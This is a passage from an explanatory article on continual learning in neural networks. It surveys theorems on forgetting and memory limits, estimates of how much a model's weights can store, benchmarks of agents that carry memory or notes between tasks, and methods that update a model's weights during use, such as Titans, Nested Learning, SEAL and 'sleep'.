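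How long a network can keep learning also depends on what reduces its plasticity. If the cause is the amount of text, a model with one billion weights could take in 1.8 trillion tokens, including its initial training, before its plasticity began to decline. A job that supplied a million tokens a week would take about 35,000 years to provide that many, though a million copies updating the same weights would take less than two weeks. If sudden changes in the data matter more, as Liu and Mou's results suggest, a model could have trouble learning after tens or hundreds of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models always changed language after five billion tokens, so their formula can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of sudden changes.

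## What mathematical results rule out

Only a proof can show that every training method will fail, because an experiment tests only particular methods. Several theorems about continual learning are of this kind, but each holds only under certain assumptions.

### Keeping every old task solved

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a learner would need in order never to forget. They give each task a pass mark, such as an average error below some value. Let S₁ be the set of all weight settings that pass task 1, S₂ the set that pass task 2, and so on. The learner sees one task at a time and may carry any extra information forward. It is optimal if its weights θₜ after each task t pass every task so far:

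θₜ ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₜ

The symbol ∩ means the settings that the sets have in common.

Knoblauch and colleagues proved that such a learner must remember which settings have passed every task so far. Suppose settings a, b and c all pass task 1, and the learner picks a. Only b and d pass the next task. Unless the learner remembers that b passed task 1 and d didn't, it can't tell which to choose. If later tasks could single out any setting, the learner has to remember the status of every one. They call this perfect memory.

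Perfect memory doesn't always require storing every example. When a linear model with d weights must fit its data exactly, each example is an equation, and at most d consistent equations can be independent, so the learner can keep d equations of d + 1 numbers each, however many tasks arrive. That is six numbers for a model with two weights and about a billion billion for one with a billion weights, which is about the size of the table of weight pairs that EWC leaves out.

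The other theorem concerns computing time. Optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets can take any shape from a broad family, such as all polytopes (shapes with flat sides). A fast method for it would therefore also solve a wide range of very difficult problems, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. The argument is that a learner that can always find a setting in the overlap of two sets can also tell whether they overlap, which Knoblauch and colleagues assume is hard.

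"Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard" illustrates its claim with a linear model whose error must stay below a limit on every training example. This illustration is unconvincing, because each training example gives two linear inequalities, and finding weights that satisfy them all is linear programming, which takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A learner that kept the old inequalities could therefore solve the problem efficiently. The claim is safer for neural networks, but fitting even a very small network exactly to a single batch of data can be NP-hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from learning in sequence.

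The memory theorem has held up better. Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replay tends to beat penalties on changing the weights. Stored examples approximate what an optimal learner would remember, while a penalty is in effect a guess about where the sets overlap. In Feng and colleagues' later comparison, simple replay finished 20 points ahead of EWC after 15 tasks, which fits this explanation.

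### Memory that grows with every task

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, worked out how many bits a learner needs. Their learner goes through the tasks once. It can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task and compute for as long as it likes. A single rule fits all the tasks, and the learner must finish with an error of at most ε on each. They proved that for some families of rules, learning about k tasks takes memory on the order of

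k · d · b / ε bits

Here b is the number of bits that describe one example. The VC dimension d is the largest number of examples that the family of rules can label in every possible way, which measures how flexible the family is. Roughly d/ε examples are enough to learn one task, so the formula gives roughly the number of bits needed to save a training set for every task.

This is surprising, because the correct rule takes only about d · b bits to write down, however many tasks there are. The learner needs more bits than that because it can't predict which details will matter.

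The proof works roughly like this. Suppose a clerk spends a week in each of k departments. Each department has d kinds of form, and each kind has one valid code. Every form the clerk sees is valid, so approving everything works perfectly. In the last week, the clerk returns to one department, sees forms with wrong codes and learns that they must be rejected. To judge new forms there, the clerk needs that department's d valid codes. The clerk didn't know in advance which department it would be, so has to have memorised all k · d codes. Memorising the wrong codes instead wouldn't help, because the proof is set up so that there are far too many.

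A second trip through the departments would solve the clerk's problem, since the clerk would know which codes to write down. Chen and colleagues showed that making c passes through the tasks reduces the memory needed to about (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b bits, leaving out logarithmic factors. For 1,000 tasks and an error of 1%, k/ε is 100,000. One pass takes about 100,000 · d · b bits, and ten passes take about 10 · d · b. Their method trains a series of simple learners, each mainly on what the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote.

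The vote usually produces a rule outside the original family. Chen and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to rules inside the family gains much less from extra passes, but neural networks aren't restricted this way.

A system that has saved its data can go over it more than once. Chen and colleagues add that a robot or self-driving car may routinely revisit similar surroundings. In their theorem, memory includes everything the learner stores, even files on a disk, so a company that saves all its data already meets the memory requirement. The theorem rules out a system of fixed total size that learns an endless series of such tasks in one pass.

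A preprint, *Context Channel Capacity* (2026), claims that a learner can't combine zero forgetting, a fixed number of weights, and updates that use only the current weights and the current task's data. By its account, replay uses more than the current task's data, adding new weights for each task gives up the fixed size, and EWC retains earlier tasks only approximately. The preprint exempts hypernetworks, which generate a separate set of weights for each task, but developers first have to train these on the tasks together, so they are little help with tasks nobody foresaw.

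### When forgetting shrinks by itself

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied plain training with no protection for old tasks. They assumed a linear model with more weights than any one task can pin down, and some setting w* that fits all the tasks. Training on each task continues until the model fits it exactly, which moves the weights to the nearest setting that does so. If e is the gap between the current weights and w*, each task replaces it with its projection onto the directions that the task leaves free:

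eₜ = Pₜ eₜ₋₁

A projection never makes e longer, so the weights never get further from w*. But it can change e's direction, and the model gets worse at an old task when e turns toward a direction that affects performance on that task.

For two tasks, the result depends on the angle θ between their inputs. If the model alternates between them for k stages, ending on the second, its average squared error is at most ½ · (cos²θ)^(k−1) · sin²θ, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible:

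| Angle between the tasks | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
| 80° | 0.015 | almost 0 |
| 0° or 90° | 0 | 0 |

The two-weight model that forgot task A had inputs 45° apart, the angle that causes the most forgetting after a single round. After many rounds, very similar tasks cause the most forgetting, because each round corrects so little of the error.

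With many tasks, each seen once, forgetting can be almost total. Suppose each of 100 tasks turns e by 0.9°. After all 100, e still has nearly 99% of its original length but is at right angles to its original direction, so the model does almost as badly as possible on the first task. To make the average over all tasks equally bad, Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks close to the first one. Liu and Mou found that gradual change protects a network's ability to learn new tasks, but in this example gradual change makes the model forget old ones.

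Forgetting shrinks towards zero if the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or arrive in random order. For random order, Evron and colleagues proved that the average error after k stages is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent examples per task. Tasks in random order turn e by large angles as well as small ones, and the large turns shorten it a lot.

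This bound is useless for a model with billions of weights unless k is also enormous, but later proofs removed the dependence on d. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved a bound that shrinks like 1/k^(1/4). They also proved that random order is enough even if no task repeats. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, reached 1/k by increasingly penalising changes to the weights as training goes on. They showed that no method can do better in the worst case, because a learner can't know about tasks it hasn't seen.

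Plain training matches this without any penalty. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) prove a 1/k rate for it, extending a result they credit to Dereziński and Dong. Ignoring constants, the first bound of 2025 guarantees an error of 0.01 after 100 million tasks, and the new one guarantees it after 100. Both bounds are for the same training method, so mathematicians had just been unable to prove how good it was.

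All these results assume that one setting of the weights fits every task. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) covers tasks whose correct weights vary around a common average. If the penalty for changing the weights must stay fixed throughout training, its best strength grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks. Each new task should therefore move the weights less in a long sequence than in a short one, much as the hundredth number in a running average counts for only a hundredth of it. Such small updates make sense if the differences between tasks are noise, but not if the model has to do the newest task well.

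There are fewer theorems about networks with hidden layers. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that plain gradient descent forgets almost nothing on a series of unrelated tasks resembling XOR, given enough data and a wide enough network, though neither is sufficient alone. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives an upper limit on forgetting that falls when the gradients of old and new tasks point the same way. Both results are encouraging, but the tasks are much more clearly defined than the work in a real job.

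### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A worst-case theorem shows that some inputs defeat every method, or at least every method of a certain kind, but not how often such inputs occur. Chen and colleagues themselves point out that learning theory had predicted severe computational obstacles, but that deep networks trained by gradient descent did remarkably well.

Approximate answers can also take much less computation or memory than perfect ones. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but a fast method can guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that detours never save distance. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems allow guarantees like this and that, when they wrote, nobody had looked for one in continual learning. In Chen and colleagues' formula, accepting an error of 1% instead of 0.1% cuts the required memory by a factor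 of ten.

Learning can get easier as related tasks accumulate. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) studies a learner that keeps about the same number of old examples from each task. When the tasks depend on one another in known ways, the learner's guarantees improve as more tasks arrive, because examples from one task also provide information about the others.

The clerk's predicament has counterparts in real work. A doctor may discover years later that a diagnosis depended on a symptom nobody had thought important. But the doctor would look up the symptom in the patient's records, which is a second pass through the data. The theorems don't establish how common such cases are, so that has to be measured in experiments on real sequences of tasks.

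### How much the weights can hold

Finite memory limits how much any learner can store, but the size of the limit matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) supports the estimate that a language model can store two bits of knowledge per weight, based on experiments with controlled collections of facts. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights can store 200 billion bits, or 25 gigabytes.

Someone who reads 30,000 new tokens a day reads about 11 million a year. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token takes 16 bits to store, so a year's reading comes to about 22 megabytes. An empty model of this size could store over 1,100 years of such reading word for word.

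Other estimates of capacity differ by a factor of more than four. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which can only be memorized, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight using random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the published figures as two to four bits, which is a little high given the 0.8-bit result.

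| Estimate | Bits per weight | Capacity of 100 billion weights | Years of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 10 GB | about 460 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 25 GB | about 1,140 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 45 GB | about 2,050 |

Even the lowest estimate allows several lifetimes of reading, but there are good reasons not to take these figures at face value:

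- **The model isn't empty.** A trillion tokens of initial training, at 16 bits each, is 80 times what the weights can hold at two bits per weight, so the model has already had to compress or discard most of it. If that training filled 99% of the capacity, the rest would last about 11 years. Marek and colleagues saw what happens when almost nothing is left, as their nearly full model lost English whenever it learned Spanish.
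- **The measured models were small.** Those of Morris and colleagues had at most 1.5 billion weights, so applying their figure to 100 billion is a big extrapolation.
- **Filling the weights takes a lot of repetition.** *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Someone learning on the job often hears a thing once.
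- **Text is compact.** Compressed video at five million bits a second would fill 25 gigabytes in 11 hours, which matters for robots.

The figures for reading and video overstate the capacity a model needs, because they assume it keeps everything. A model that already predicts a sentence well has little new to store from it, and a robot doesn't need every frame of an empty corridor. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to stop a large model from learning one person's job. It is a more serious problem for small models, and for a single model that has to learn every customer's job at once.

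Low-rank adapters seem to have similar capacity per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per adapter weight on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which may be an underestimate. At that capacity, a year of reading would need about 88 million adapter weights. When some of the models were given more random text than they could learn in the time allowed, the adapter learned the text's general statistics but memorised none of the individual sequences. An adapter with enough capacity in theory could therefore still fail to learn what its user told it last week.

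### Which limits apply to people too

The mathematical limits on learning apply to every learner, including people. People have finite memories and can't know which details of today's work will matter in ten years. No single rule can satisfy contradictory demands, and nobody can be sure of doing well on a task unlike any they have seen. These limits therefore can't explain why Dwarkesh Patel's human editors improve over six months while his language models don't.

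The more restrictive results depend on stronger assumptions. The memory bound that grows with every task applies to a learner that sees each task once, and it falls steeply if the learner can revisit old data. Near-total forgetting in linear regression occurs only with plain training on a carefully chosen order of tasks. Storing the equations would prevent it, so it is a training artefact by the definition used here. The three-way conflict in *Context Channel Capacity* also disappears if a system can reread its records.

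People do some of this too, by keeping notes and practising old skills, but much less than these theorems would suggest. They manage because they accept mild forgetting and the tasks in a working life have a lot in common. None of the theorems prevents a neural network from doing the same.

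## Whether agents improve with experience while their weights stay fixed

The theorems about memory place the tightest limits on a learner that sees each task once and can't go back. Most commercial agents can go back, because the software around them can save a record of every task and load it later, even though their weights stay fixed. In 2026, several research groups measured how much these records help.

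### How a frozen model carries experience forward

Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's sales database, and on Monday it discovers that one table lists prices in cents. There are several ways to give it that fact again on Tuesday.

The simplest method is to keep the full history. The harness puts everything from Monday (the questions, the database queries, the results and any corrections) in front of Tuesday's first question, and the model learns from it in context. This loses nothing, but the history takes up more of the context window with every question.

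The agent can instead write notes, such as "Electronics prices are in cents", and load only those. Notes are short, but the agent has to guess on Monday what will matter later.

With retrieval, the harness saves many separate records and loads only the ones that look relevant. Typically, a small model turns each record and the new question into lists of numbers, and the harness picks the records whose lists are most similar to the question's. The store can be enormous, but if a useful record doesn't resemble the question, the agent never sees it.

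Compaction keeps a long session going when its history has nearly filled the context window. The harness has the model summarise the history, then continues from the summary. This step lost the improvements Dwarkesh Patel had seen while using Claude Code.

### Measuring what experience adds

A model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them, as Asawa (2026) points out in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about a test he helped build. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from existing ability by giving agents six kinds of work: fixing bugs in two code libraries, querying a database, monitoring radio channels, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patients' survival and playing poker. Each kind has 12 to 120 assignments that share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's betting habits, that a model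 could not have learned in its original training.

Asawa and colleagues ran each agent on the same assignments with its history and without it, and defined its gain as

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The agent's gain is divided by the most it could have gained. On the database task, where the maximum is 40 points, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.2 without its history and 22.1 with it. It gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or about 44%.

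That task consists of 40 questions about product reviews, in a database with abbreviated names and traps such as electronics prices listed in cents when all others are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a right answer earns more points if it took fewer queries. After question 20, the database gains a column of updated electronics prices but keeps the old one, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier gets a plausible but wrong answer. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to incorrect early beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

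Over all six kinds of work, the best system was Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, which gained 25.4%. The most expensive was ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons and edits it after each assignment. It gained 8.6%. But ACE ran on a different model, GPT-5.4, so it is fairer to compare the systems that used that model:

| System running GPT-5.4 | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
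| Mem0 (retrieval) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent (compaction) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE (playbook) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 did equally well at the same cost. The full-history figure is also uncertain by about nine points either way.

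The radio task shows that a playbook can lose information the agent needs. Each scan reveals only the transmitters active at that moment, and the agent has to list all occupied channels, including ones that have gone quiet. GPT-5.4 scored 46 out of 90 with its full history and 20 with ACE's playbook, the same as with no memory.

More capable models didn't always learn more. Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. The test probably also favors keeping an agent's full history in context, because its longest series is 120 assignments. A year of work would be much harder to fit into a context window.

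### Notes that help and notes that hurt

A model's own notes can help it on one task and hurt it on another. On the sales forecasts, Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.1 out of 12 with a notepad, the highest of any system, and 4.3 without one. At poker, it won 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) over 120 hands without notes and 115 with them. The opponent changes its style four times during the game, so notes that were right about one style may have made the model lose money against the next.

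Agents also misjudged how much to trust new evidence. In the sales task, one agent decided after a single round of feedback that it had forecast too many king-size beds in New York, so it predicted flat sales for the next five years. After the next round, it decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth of about 16% a year. In the survival task, an agent had seen evidence from earlier studies about 28 groups of patients that the current study didn't cover. It dismissed those groups as irrelevant and entered the same estimates for all of them. No system learned much on that task, although experts had confirmed that it was learnable.

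Agents still do better with some memory than with none. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of harness and memory, each with ten models, over 30 simulated workdays. Every combination with memory did better than the same harness without it. But many harnesses already have a built-in way to keep notes, and adding a specialised memory system to these lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

Notes do harm partly because a lesson from one kind of task can be bad advice for another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests this on code repair. An agent's average performance was 0.713 when it consulted all its saved lessons for every task and 0.816 when it consulted only those from the same family of tasks, although the stored lessons were identical. In a larger set of 27 runs, the agent that shared its lessons across families did slightly worse than one that never saved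 any.

Tasks that share notes can interfere with one another, much as tasks that share weights do. Keeping separate notes for each family of tasks prevents this, but then a lesson from one family can't help with another.

### Faster work and better work

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do machine-learning research, such as building a model to forecast electricity use. Each agent worked through a series of three to five related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. It either kept one session going throughout or started a new session for each problem. The researchers scored solutions from 0 to 100.

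The agents that kept their sessions led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Much of the early lead came from submitting a first solution sooner, since an agent scores zero until it does. Once Qin and colleagues allowed for the timing and quality of that first solution, the advantage disappeared for all five agents.

Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with much better solutions when it had a history, scoring 7.6 points higher. The two agents that did best without history, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ended slightly worse with it. They already scored about 80, so they may have had less to gain. Most comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs. Saving time is still valuable, and a new employee who reached the same result in half the time would have learned something.

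Qin and colleagues also tested whether agents were using knowledge of the earlier problems. Here every agent started afresh on energy forecasting, but some could read cards of lessons from earlier problems in the same series, some got cards from an unrelated series, and some got no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the related ones, so the cards may have helped mainly as reminders of good general practice.

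*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents improved a lot after one practice chore but did not consistently benefit from more. The agents did simulated housework, choosing each action from a list. Without practice, they completed 8% of the harder chores, averaged over eight combinations of model and harness. After two easier chores, they completed 35% with the full history in context and 30% with a written summary of what they had learned.

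The agents may have learned how the simulator works from the first chore and had little left to learn after that. For example, they had to walk to an object and look at it before they could pick it up. A few short chores can't show whether agents would level off like this in a real job.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues criticise tests that give agents a sequence of tasks with little analysis of how the tasks are related. A rising score in such a test could come from useful experience or just from later tasks being easier. Their test uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks.

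*Continual Learning Exam* has carefully linked assignments. In one of its 120 tasks, the agent helps a team that maintains an old chip design. It lists the outside bug fixes that affect the chip, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts a fix, checks the chip's security and writes warnings for customers. But the exam has no comparison run in which agents lose their notes between tasks, so we can't tell from the best system's 47.7% pass rate how much it learned.

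With a second attempt allowed, the best system passed 86% of the first assignments. Among the tasks it could still continue, it passed 66% of the second assignments, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. If it had learned a lot along the way, one might expect these rates to rise, especially as the tasks it was worst at had already dropped out. They don't clearly rise, but the later assignments have longer checklists, so learning could have offset the growing difficulty.

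Pass rates depended heavily on the harness. Given a second attempt, the same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in a harness called Hermes and 17% in one called OpenClaw. Hermes may keep better notes, or it may just help models use their tools.

### Context compared with weight updates

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared learning through context with learning through weight updates on the same tasks. The researchers tested a Qwen model with nine billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings: a code library, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model was scored only on the 16 attempts it made at each task before it could learn from any of them, so its score depended on what it had learned from earlier tasks.

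With no learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Putting past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4% under the best of four rules for choosing which attempts to keep. No method that only updated weights did as well. Combining the best rule with reinforcement learning, which trained a small adapter, raised the success rate to 51.6%.

With past attempts in its context, the model looked up fewer things it already knew, but it often skipped inspecting the current problem or checking its answer. Skipping these steps could also explain why agents miss a change in a database. Reinforcement learning restored some of the checking without bringing back the needless lookups. The extra 2.2 points are a small gain for the effort of training, but each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, which may be too few for weight updates to show their full benefit.

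*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that rewriting a model's instructions is not enough for most kinds of change, but its results depend on what has to be learned. When facts in Wikipedia changed, GEPA, which rewrites instructions, learned the new facts better than any method that changed the weights, though its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation, which changes the weights, learned less, and its score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

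Instructions did worse when the pattern was weak. In another test, models read companies' annual reports, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. ACE's playbook fitted past years but failed on future ones, where self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy. Few future years remained when it reached that figure, so a rising market might account for it. Still, a weak tendency spread over many documents would plausibly be hard to write down as advice.

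Both of those tests used one model with eight billion weights, and larger models usually make better use of their context. In a test with web apps, ACE's playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on chains of three linked steps from 32% to 47%. On chains of ten steps, the success rate was close to zero with or without the playbook.

### Two years of work in one context

Dario Amodei's argument that longer contexts can replace learning on the job holds only if those contexts can cover months or years. An agent that takes in 30,000 tokens a day would take in 15 million over 500 working days, or about two years. The leading commercial models of January 2026, with context windows of one to two million tokens, could hold 33 to 67 days of that. Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, an open model it released in 2025, but even that would hold two-thirds of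 the total.

As plain text, 15 million tokens take up only about 60 megabytes. The difficulty is the working state that the model keeps for them. For each token it has read, every layer of a transformer stores keys, which later tokens use to judge how relevant that token is, and values, which hold the information they take from it. These come in several sets per layer, called heads. The number of bytes per token is

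2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 is for keys and values. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and stores keys and values for eight heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that makes 327,680 bytes per token, or 4.9 terabytes for 15 million tokens. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one agent's history would fill 62 of them. The chips would also have to read through all of it for every token the agent wrote.

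Newer designs need much less. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, compresses the keys and values in each of its 61 layers into 576 numbers per token. That reduces the total to about 1.05 terabytes, even though the model has nearly ten times as many weights as Llama. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers look back only 1,024 tokens, so only the sixth has to keep the whole history. With the same design, Llama's 4.9 terabytes would shrink to about 0.8. A model that used both methods might need under 0.2 terabytes, which would fit on three chips. As far as storage goes, Amodei seems to be right that this is an engineering problem.

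A model that can hold its whole history may still use it poorly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that performance can depend strongly on where in a long input the relevant information appears. Layers that process only recent text could make this worse, since fewer parts of the model would have access to earlier text.

An agent can also leave the 60 megabytes on a disk and load the parts it needs. This works well when a single record contains the answer, such as which column holds the current prices. It is less promising for the job Patel has in mind. His editors learned his taste from hundreds of small corrections, and no single correction contains it. An agent would have to reread much of the history and work out the pattern again for each video, or work it out once and write it down. So far, agents are unreliable at deciding what to write down and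 when to stop relying on it.

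## Models that change their weights during use

An agent that depends on notes has to decide what to write down. A model could instead train on whatever it reads during use, so that experience changes its weights and doesn't have to stay in the context window. Researchers call this test-time training.

### Training on the input

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the simplest form of the idea. As the model reads a text, it predicts each token before seeing it, then adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely:

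Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ is the weights after token t, η is the step size, and ℓₜ is the loss on token t, which is −ln of the probability the model assigned to that token.

Suppose a document keeps mentioning a Dr Okafor, and after "Dr" the model must choose between "Okafor" and "Smith". Let a single weight w be the score for "Okafor" minus the score for "Smith", so the probability of "Okafor" is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w starts at −2, that probability is 12%. When "Okafor" appears, the gradient of the loss is the probability minus 1, or −0.88, so an update with a learning rate of 1 raises w to −1.12 and the probability to 25%. A second mention raises it to 41%. Because the change is stored in the weight, the probability stays at 41% even after the earlier pages have left the model's context window.

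Ordinary training finds weights that predict well as they are, but a quick update during use may not improve them much. Test-time training therefore needs an outer training phase before release. In this phase, the model reads a text and makes all its inner updates, while the training program averages the losses along the way. The program then changes the starting weights, W₀, to lower that average, which requires taking the gradient of a calculation that contains gradients.

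Tandon and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a small model with no attention layers, which could see only the current token. Inner updates barely helped the model after ordinary training, but after outer training they made it almost as good as a model with full attention on texts of 128 tokens.

The full system is a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Each part that changes has a fixed part beside it to protect what the model learned in its original training. The largest version had three billion weights. On books, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, the system predicted the text slightly better than a transformer of the same size with full attention, and it read the longest contexts 2.7 times as fast. Without the updates, the short-window design did worst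 of all the methods at 128,000 tokens, so the updates carried useful information forward.

Some of the advantage over full attention appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so it does not come from memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will handle the text after that.

The system recalled details very poorly. When the researchers hid a string in 128,000 tokens of text and asked for it, a model with full attention found the easiest kind of string 99% of the time and the hardest kind 64% of the time. The system found them 6% and 3% of the time. Its attention window covers about 6% of the text, so it probably succeeded only when the string was still in the window. An assistant like this might learn a client's preferences but would still need notes for the client's account number. Training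 on 8,000-token contexts was also 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer, and developers usually do most of their training on short contexts.

### A memory for surprises

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put the changing weights in a separate memory network. For every token, the model computes a key and a value, and the memory learns to produce the value when given the key. Its update has two parts:

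Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

M stands for the memory's weights, and ℓ is the squared difference between the memory's answer and the correct value. Surprising input produces a larger gradient, which changes the memory more. If the memory answers 1, a correct value of 3 produces a gradient 20 times as large as a correct value of 1.1 does. The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries over some of the previous surprise, which helps the memory keep what came just after a surprising event, and αₜ makes old contents fade. In the outer phase, the model learns how to set α, η and θ for each token.

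The models had 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the strongest rival. One version found at least 95% of strings hidden in 16,000 tokens, while three rival designs that compress the past found at most 88% of the easiest kind and none of the hardest. Removing the memory's fading hurt performance more than removing any other part of the memory.

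Tandon and colleagues tested a design that they say Titans resembles, and it found only 34% to 43% of strings hidden in 16,000 tokens. The tests and training differed, so this doesn't refute the Titans result, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the system and confirmed that the memory makes up for some of the information lost when a long text is split into chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the network was frozen was not enough for meaningful learning during use, which is discouraging for companies hoping to attach such a memory to an existing model.

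### Parts that change at different rates

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer as having parts that change at two extreme rates. Attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone, while the layers that store knowledge from training stay fixed after it. The paper's model, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at rates between these extremes. With intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, for example, the first block would update ten times over 10,000 tokens, the second twice and the third once. When a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it, so the model can partly recover what it forgot.

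According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the most relevant experiments added these blocks to an existing model, Llama 3, and trained its eight-billion-weight version on another 15 billion tokens. The model was then given two new languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and had to translate both into English. Using in-context learning, it lost most of its gains on the first language when given the second. With blocks that updated at three different rates, Hope did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Hope also beat elastic weight consolidation at sorting text into a growing list of categories.

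Another result came from a version of Hope that the researchers had fine-tuned for the test. It answered over 90% of questions about facts scattered through 10 million tokens, while GPT-4, which they had not fine-tuned, failed somewhere between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Hope did much worse without the fine-tuning, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

Two languages are also a very short sequence of tasks. Bing Liu thought Hope merely forgot a little less, and told Transformer that "the idea was already around". Tandon and colleagues trace networks with fast-changing weights back to the 1980s, which supports his point. Transformer also reports that Google didn't test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings, and quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton, who considered it "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Behrouz himself doubted that his work was enough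 to solve continual learning.

### Models that write their own lessons

Tandon and colleagues' model returns to its original weights for each new text, while SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), is meant to learn permanently. Given a new passage, the model writes its own training notes. A copy of the model trains on the notes and then answers questions without seeing the passage. If the notes improve the copy's answers, the training program rewards the model for writing them, so it gradually learns to write more useful notes.

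Google researchers later combined this idea with Hope's blocks in a method they call "sleep" (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, *Language Models Need Sleep*, 2026). A first version of the paper became public in September 2025. News reports, such as DonanımHaber's in Turkish, described the method as a system that naps to consolidate what it has learned.

During sleep, the model takes in no new material. Before a fast block changes, the system adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. It trains only these new weights, using text the model generates itself, until the model with the changed fast block answers much as it did before the change. It can then clear the fast block's temporary weights. In a second stage, "dreaming", the model writes practice material as SEAL does, using randomly chosen parts of the network to add variety. The system keeps the examples that would change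 the weights most, plus a few random ones, and rewards those that improve a test copy of the model.

Behrouz and colleagues compared the methods on questions about short passages, with the passages out of sight:

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training without self-written notes | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
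| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

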